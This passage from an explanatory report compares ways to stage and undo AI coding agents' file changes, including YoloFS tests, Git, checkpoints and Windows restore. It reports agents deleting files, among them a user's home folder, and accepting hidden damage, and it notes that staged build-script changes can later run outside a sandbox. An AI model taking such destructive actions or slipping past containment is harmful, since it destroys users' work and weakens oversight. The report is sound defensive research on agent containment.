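Unlike an approval prompt for the build command, the prompt in step 3 names the private key, which a build has no obvious reason to read. If the user allowed access anyway, YoloFS would still stage any changes to the key, but it could not stop the script from sending a copy to an attacker.

On Windows, Ana has to restart a program after adding it to the list of allowed apps. YoloFS instead suspends the program and lets it continue from where it stopped once the user approves, but the program stays suspended while the user is away.

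### Tests of YoloFS

#### Hidden damage

Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. One command was meant to check code for errors but deleted source files, and another was meant to clean up but also deleted the project's documentation. In three projects the agent could read the whole script. In five, other scripts concealed the damage, and in the remaining three the command was a compiled program with no source code available.

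The researchers ran Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without YoloFS. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 projects. With it, the agent saw a list of changed files after each command and reversed the damage in eight projects, although nobody had told it to look for problems. In one, it said that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool" and restored them.

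In the other three projects, the agent accepted the damage because it seemed to fit the task. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal. The deletion was only staged, so the real files were still intact and a user could have rejected the change.

Eleven projects are too few to establish how often agents will correct themselves. If the 11 were a random sample, the result would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 94%. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code each, so a missing file was easier to notice than it would be among thousands of changes.

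The test also covered only damage that a command did without the agent's knowledge. In the public reports, agents more often chose the wrong action themselves. An agent that has misunderstood its task may see only the changes it expected and find nothing to correct. But the agent that deleted Matt Shumer's home folder meant to delete a temporary folder, so a list of his missing documents might well have alerted it.

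#### Prompts on routine tasks

Zhong and colleagues also tested 112 simple tasks, such as reading, moving or deleting a file inside or outside the project folder. Copilot used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as well, Codex used GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini used Gemini 3 Flash.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Prompts per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
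| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of prompts from Claude Code without reducing its success, and it eliminated prompts inside the project folder. Codex also needed no prompts there, because its sandbox lets the agent change the project freely, but those changes take effect immediately.

YoloFS also reduces prompts by applying each answer to one file or folder, whichever command the agent uses. By contrast, when Codex offered to stop asking about a command that edits files in place, accepting would have applied to any file the command might edit later.

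The test measured how often agents prompt users but not how well users respond, because the software running it chose "allow" every time. Each task was also a single file operation, so the results may not hold for long assignments.

#### Speed

YoloFS adds little delay. Its speed in reading and writing a large file was within about 3% of the ordinary Linux file system's. In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, the only noticeable delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. A greater obstacle for Ana is that YoloFS is a Linux kernel module, so she can't use it to protect files in Windows.

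### Undo compared with refusal

*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares undoing an agent's actions with refusing them in advance. AgentRewind lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint and leave itself a note about what went wrong. It restores both the files and the text the model was working from, so the agent doesn't continue as if the undone work were still in place.

On a set of 82 long engineering tasks, AgentRewind completed more tasks than three other agents, both with GPT-5.4 and with GPT-5.4 mini. One of the other agents carried on from wherever it was, one started again after each failure, and one had a second model review its actions in advance. With GPT-5.4, the reviewed agent did markedly worse than the one that carried on.

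This suggests that undo interferes less with useful work than refusal does. But the benchmark counted finished tasks, not damage, and tested only one reviewer, so it does not show that undo can safely replace refusal.

Restoring files can also cause problems for programs that are still running. *DeltaBox* (2026) notes that if a system rolls back only the files, the programs' memory no longer matches them. A program might then save the version of a document it still has in memory over the restored one. DeltaBox restores files and memory together.

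### Version control and ordinary backups

Programmers already have a form of undo in version control. Git, the most common system, lets them commit versions of a project's files and return to any of them later. Git cannot restore uncommitted work, and it covers only the files in one project. An agent can also destroy uncommitted work by running the Git command "git reset --hard". YoloFS stages changes to Git's own files like any others, so the user could recover even from damage to the version history.

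Git's own undo methods can also be incomplete. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) tested a standard way of reversing a commit and found that it did not fully restore a project that was in the middle of a merge.

Some harnesses have an undo feature. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each of the user's messages, but Anthropic warns that these checkpoints track only edits made with Claude Code's file tools, not changes made by shell commands, and that they usually cannot restore edits made by sub-agents. These gaps are large, since shell commands accounted for 65% of the damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes a harness called OpenDev that takes hidden Git snapshots. Its undo command compares the current files with a snapshot and restores those that differ.

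Since June 2026, Windows 11 has had a broader way to undo changes, called point-in-time restore. It takes a snapshot of the computer every 24 hours, including the user's files, and keeps it for up to 72 hours (Vargas, 2026, *Point-in-time restore for Windows 11 is now generally available*). It is on by default on most home computers with at least 200 GB on the Windows drive. If an agent ruined Ana's letters at five in the afternoon and Windows had taken its last snapshot at midnight, she could get the letters back but would lose 17 hours of other changes. According to Microsoft's *Point-in-time restore for Windows*, a restore does not affect other drives or files stored in OneDrive.

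| Method | What it can restore | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| OneDrive restore | The whole OneDrive, to any point in the last 30 days | Files outside OneDrive |
| Windows point-in-time restore | The whole Windows drive, to a snapshot from the last 72 hours | Other drives, OneDrive, and work since the snapshot |
| Git | Committed versions of a project's files | Uncommitted work and files outside the project |
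| Claude Code checkpoints | Edits made with its file tools | Shell commands and most edits by sub-agents |
| YoloFS | Any file change made through it and not yet committed | Changes the user has committed, leaks and remote actions |

Staging is the most precise of these methods because it separates the agent's changes from the user's. But it is temporary, so it does not replace backups. If Ana commits a bad change and notices a week later, she needs a backup to restore the earlier version.

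### Leaks and remote actions

Waghmare and Sufi set out three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the change. Staging meets the first two conditions for local files, because the originals never change, but it cannot guarantee the third. If Ana's agent emails a staged spreadsheet to her accountant, the accountant will still have a copy after Ana discards hers.

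The same problem affects any action in a remote service. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) observes that a file snapshot cannot "un-send" a web request. It suggests that a sandbox should have a way to reverse every request it permits, so that if an agent rents a server and a later check fails, the sandbox can shut the server down. Shutting it down would stop further charges but not refund earlier ones, and many actions cannot be reversed.

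Research on this problem is at an early stage. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined included any way to roll back an action. It also notes that an agent's effects on outside systems often cannot be literally undone. For now, an agent that can send messages or change remote data needs limits on those actions in advance, even if its file changes can be undone.

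### Reviewing a long list of changes

With staging, the user makes one large decision instead of many small ones. *Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a private copy of the project and prompts the user mainly when the agent wants to copy its changes back. Zhao analysed 28,087 tool calls from 52 real coding sessions. Prompting before every change would have interrupted 53.31% of the calls, or about 288 per session. Aegis OS would have interrupted 1.12%, or about six per session.

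Each of the six prompts may cover dozens of files, and the user could approve all six without reading them. Approval fatigue might be milder with so few prompts, since Claude Code users reject plans for whole tasks far more often than they reject individual commands. But neither Zhong and colleagues nor Zhao reports testing whether people notice a harmful change in a staged list.

A good summary would help Ana check her agent's changes. When the agent finishes renaming her letters, the summary should show 200 files renamed, none deleted and none edited. If it shows 188 renamed and 12 deleted, she can tell something is wrong without reading every name. For the receipts task, she should expect one new file and no other changes. Ana could catch most of the worst damage from these counts, but not a wrong date in a file name or a wrong amount in the spreadsheet.

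She has to look at the contents to find those errors. Programmers usually review changes line by line, which works poorly for office documents. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a staging system that shows changes in a form suited to each file type, such as cells for a spreadsheet, slides for a presentation, and previews for a word-processing document.

Some changes cause harm only after the user commits them. For example, an agent could add a command to a project's build script, and the command would run outside the sandbox the next time the user built the project. Aegis OS therefore has extra checks for changes to build scripts and similar files. It also lets users allow commits without further prompts for a limited time, which is convenient but means they don't review those changes first.

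### Files the user edits meanwhile

Ana may keep using her files while an agent works on them. Suppose the agent stages a new version of her budget at 2:00, Ana corrects a figure in the original at 2:30, and she commits the agent's changes at 3:00. If the system replaces the original with the staged version, it erases her correction. Zhong and colleagues leave this kind of conflict to other systems.

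One solution is to stop an agent from overwriting a file that has changed since the agent read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) does this for several agents working on the same project. The system rejects the late change and gives the agent the file's current contents and a list of differences so it can try again.

Another option is a three-way merge, which compares the file as the agent first found it, the agent's version and the user's current version. If Ana and the agent changed different lines, the merge keeps both changes. If they changed the same line, someone has to choose between them. In Zhao's tests, Aegis OS preserved all the edits to separate lines and detected all ten conflicts in which two agents had edited the same lines.

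The same difficulty arises when a user undoes a change after committing it. Waghmare and Sufi tested several ways of reversing an agent's edit to a text file that someone else had since edited. Restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased the other person's work. A three-way merge kept that work when it was in a separate paragraph, and left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

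Changes to different lines can still be incompatible. Ana might convert her budget from dollars to euros while the agent adds a new expense in dollars. Aegis OS can run a test before it commits changes, and in Zhao's experiment this caught all ten such conflicts. Software projects often have such tests, but a household budget does not, so Ana would have to spot the error herself.
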